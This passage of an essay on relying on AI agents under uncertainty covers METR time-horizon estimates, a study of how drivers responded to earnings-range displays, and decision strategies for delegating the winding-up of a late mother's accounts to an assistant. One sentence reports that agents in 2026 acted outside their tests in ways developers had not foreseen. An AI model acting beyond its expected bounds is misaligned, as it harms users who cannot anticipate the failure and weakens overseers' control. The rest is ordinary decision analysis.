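If a two-hour job is worth handing over at any chance above 80%, she doesn't need to know which column is right. She is like the banker whose whole range of estimates lay above the threshold for lending. For a 40-hour job, the columns differ on whether the agent will probably succeed, and she would do better to divide the work into parts she can check.

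All of this applies only to work that resembles METR's software tasks, and the figures are only an error profile. In 2026, agents acted outside their tests in ways their developers had not foreseen, and no time horizon gives a probability for such behavior.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far above the best existing models, The Decoder reports. This is an estimate in Knight's sense. Someone who acts on it is relying on METR, and to some extent on OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

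### Showing users the range

A developer who has only a range could show it to users and let them decide how far to rely on the system. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024, presented at a conference in 2025) tested this with 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash, who had money at stake. They gave the drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers worked in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston, and used the tool on seven days within two weeks.

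The researchers divided them among four displays. The first gave average earnings for the week, and the second gave average earnings for each day. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of drivers' past earnings. The fourth showed the same ranges with more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average rather than what "you" would earn.

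| Display | Trust before use, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Estimated chance of continuing to rely after a disappointing day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 32% |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 50% |
| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 59% |

A disappointing day here is one when a driver felt he had earned less than both the tool's estimate and his own expectations. Ranges raised initial trust compared with the weekly average, although Chen and colleagues had predicted that they would lower trust by making errors more visible. Cautious wording removed the gain. Drivers shown daily averages or cautiously worded ranges were more likely to keep relying on the tool than those shown the weekly average. By the end, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

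These results are tentative because each group had only about 13 people and the researchers made many comparisons. Eighteen drivers also did not complete all seven days, and the researchers counted a missed daily survey as a sign that the driver had stopped relying on the tool. The results do show that trust and reliance can diverge. Drivers who saw the cautious wording reported less trust from day to day than those who saw plain ranges, but they showed no sign of relying on the tool less.

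The experiment measured how much drivers relied on the tool, not whether they were right to rely on it. To judge that, the researchers would have had to compare what drivers earned by following the schedule with what they would have earned by following their own plans, as Guo and colleagues' method requires. The interviews give some reason to doubt that the reliance was justified. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges paid particular attention to the optimistic figure. One of those three lost confidence in the tool, partly because he thought the pessimistic figure was too low to be credible.

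Displays of this kind can show only uncertainty that somebody has already turned into risk. The ranges came from earnings in August 2023, so they included the ordinary difference between a good Friday and a bad one, but not a change in how the platforms pay. Benk and Sokol also cite *More is not better*, a 2026 paper by Victor Ojewale and colleagues on visual uncertainty cues in language models. Its title suggests that adding cues does not reliably solve the problem either.

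### Acting without odds

People often manage without odds by settling in advance how they will decide. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) describes several such strategies, which spare people from weighing pros and cons in every case. Making a rule takes hard thinking beforehand but little afterwards. Taking small steps, or picking an option at random, takes little effort at either time. Delegating also takes little effort beforehand, but it shifts the later burden to others, as some strategies do according to the summary of the article reprinted in *Decisions about Decisions* (2023).

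Benk and Sokol count acting on an AI's recommendation as delegation, which can range from asking for an opinion to giving up control. But someone who delegates can use the other strategies to limit what they hand over. Suppose a man asks an assistant to wind up his late mother's affairs, including her subscriptions, email, phone contract and online photographs. He can't list everything that might go wrong. Cancelling her phone contract, for example, may cut off the number her bank sends security codes to.

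| Strategy | An instruction he could give | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Never delete anything | It forbids deleting junk mail and allows the phone to be cut off |
| Presumption | Treat a subscription as unwanted unless someone has used it since she died | The assistant may miss the sign that somebody is using it |
| Standard | Take reasonable care | The assistant's idea of reasonable care may differ from his |
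| Routine | Send me a list each evening of what you will close tomorrow | He may stop reading the lists |
| Heuristic | Begin with whatever costs most | The price of an account doesn't show what else depends on it |
| Small steps | Cancel one streaming service, wait a week, then continue | The work takes months, and some steps have no smaller version |
| Picking | Cancel the magazines in any order | He must be right that the order doesn't matter |
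| Full delegation | Do whatever needs doing | The assistant also decides what needs doing |

Which of these he needs depends largely on whether he can undo a step. If the assistant cancels a streaming service, it saves him 10 minutes, but he needs 20 minutes to restore the service if the cancellation was a mistake. By Coleman's rule, he should let the assistant go ahead if the chance that it is right exceeds 20/30, or two thirds. He can be confident of that without a precise figure. Deleting the photographs would also save him 10 minutes, but he can't put a value on losing them, so the rule gives him no threshold. He can instead spend an hour copying them to a disk, which makes the deletion safe because he can reverse it, and he doesn't have to estimate a probability.

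He can therefore delegate reversible steps fairly freely, keeping them small so that he notices a mistake before the assistant repeats it 40 times. For irreversible steps, he needs to make the assistant ask him first or find a way to make them reversible, because small steps don't help when the first one does all the harm. Requiring approval works only while he reads the requests properly, and he is less likely to do that if the assistant also asks him about every magazine.

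Unfortunately, he may not know which steps are irreversible. He may expect to fix a cancelled phone contract with a call, not realising that the company can give his number to somebody else. The assistant should therefore treat a step as irreversible until one of them has found out how to undo it. This will sometimes delay harmless steps, and if the assistant looks up the terms, he is still relying on it for the answer.

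These strategies, like the heuristics people use in trust games, remain usable after somebody publishes the odds, so they best fit the uncalculated-reliance version of the uncertainty requirement. As with strange errors in medicine, he has less reason to feel wronged by a failure nobody could have anticipated than by a broken promise, such as the assistant deleting the photographs after its developer had said it would always ask first.
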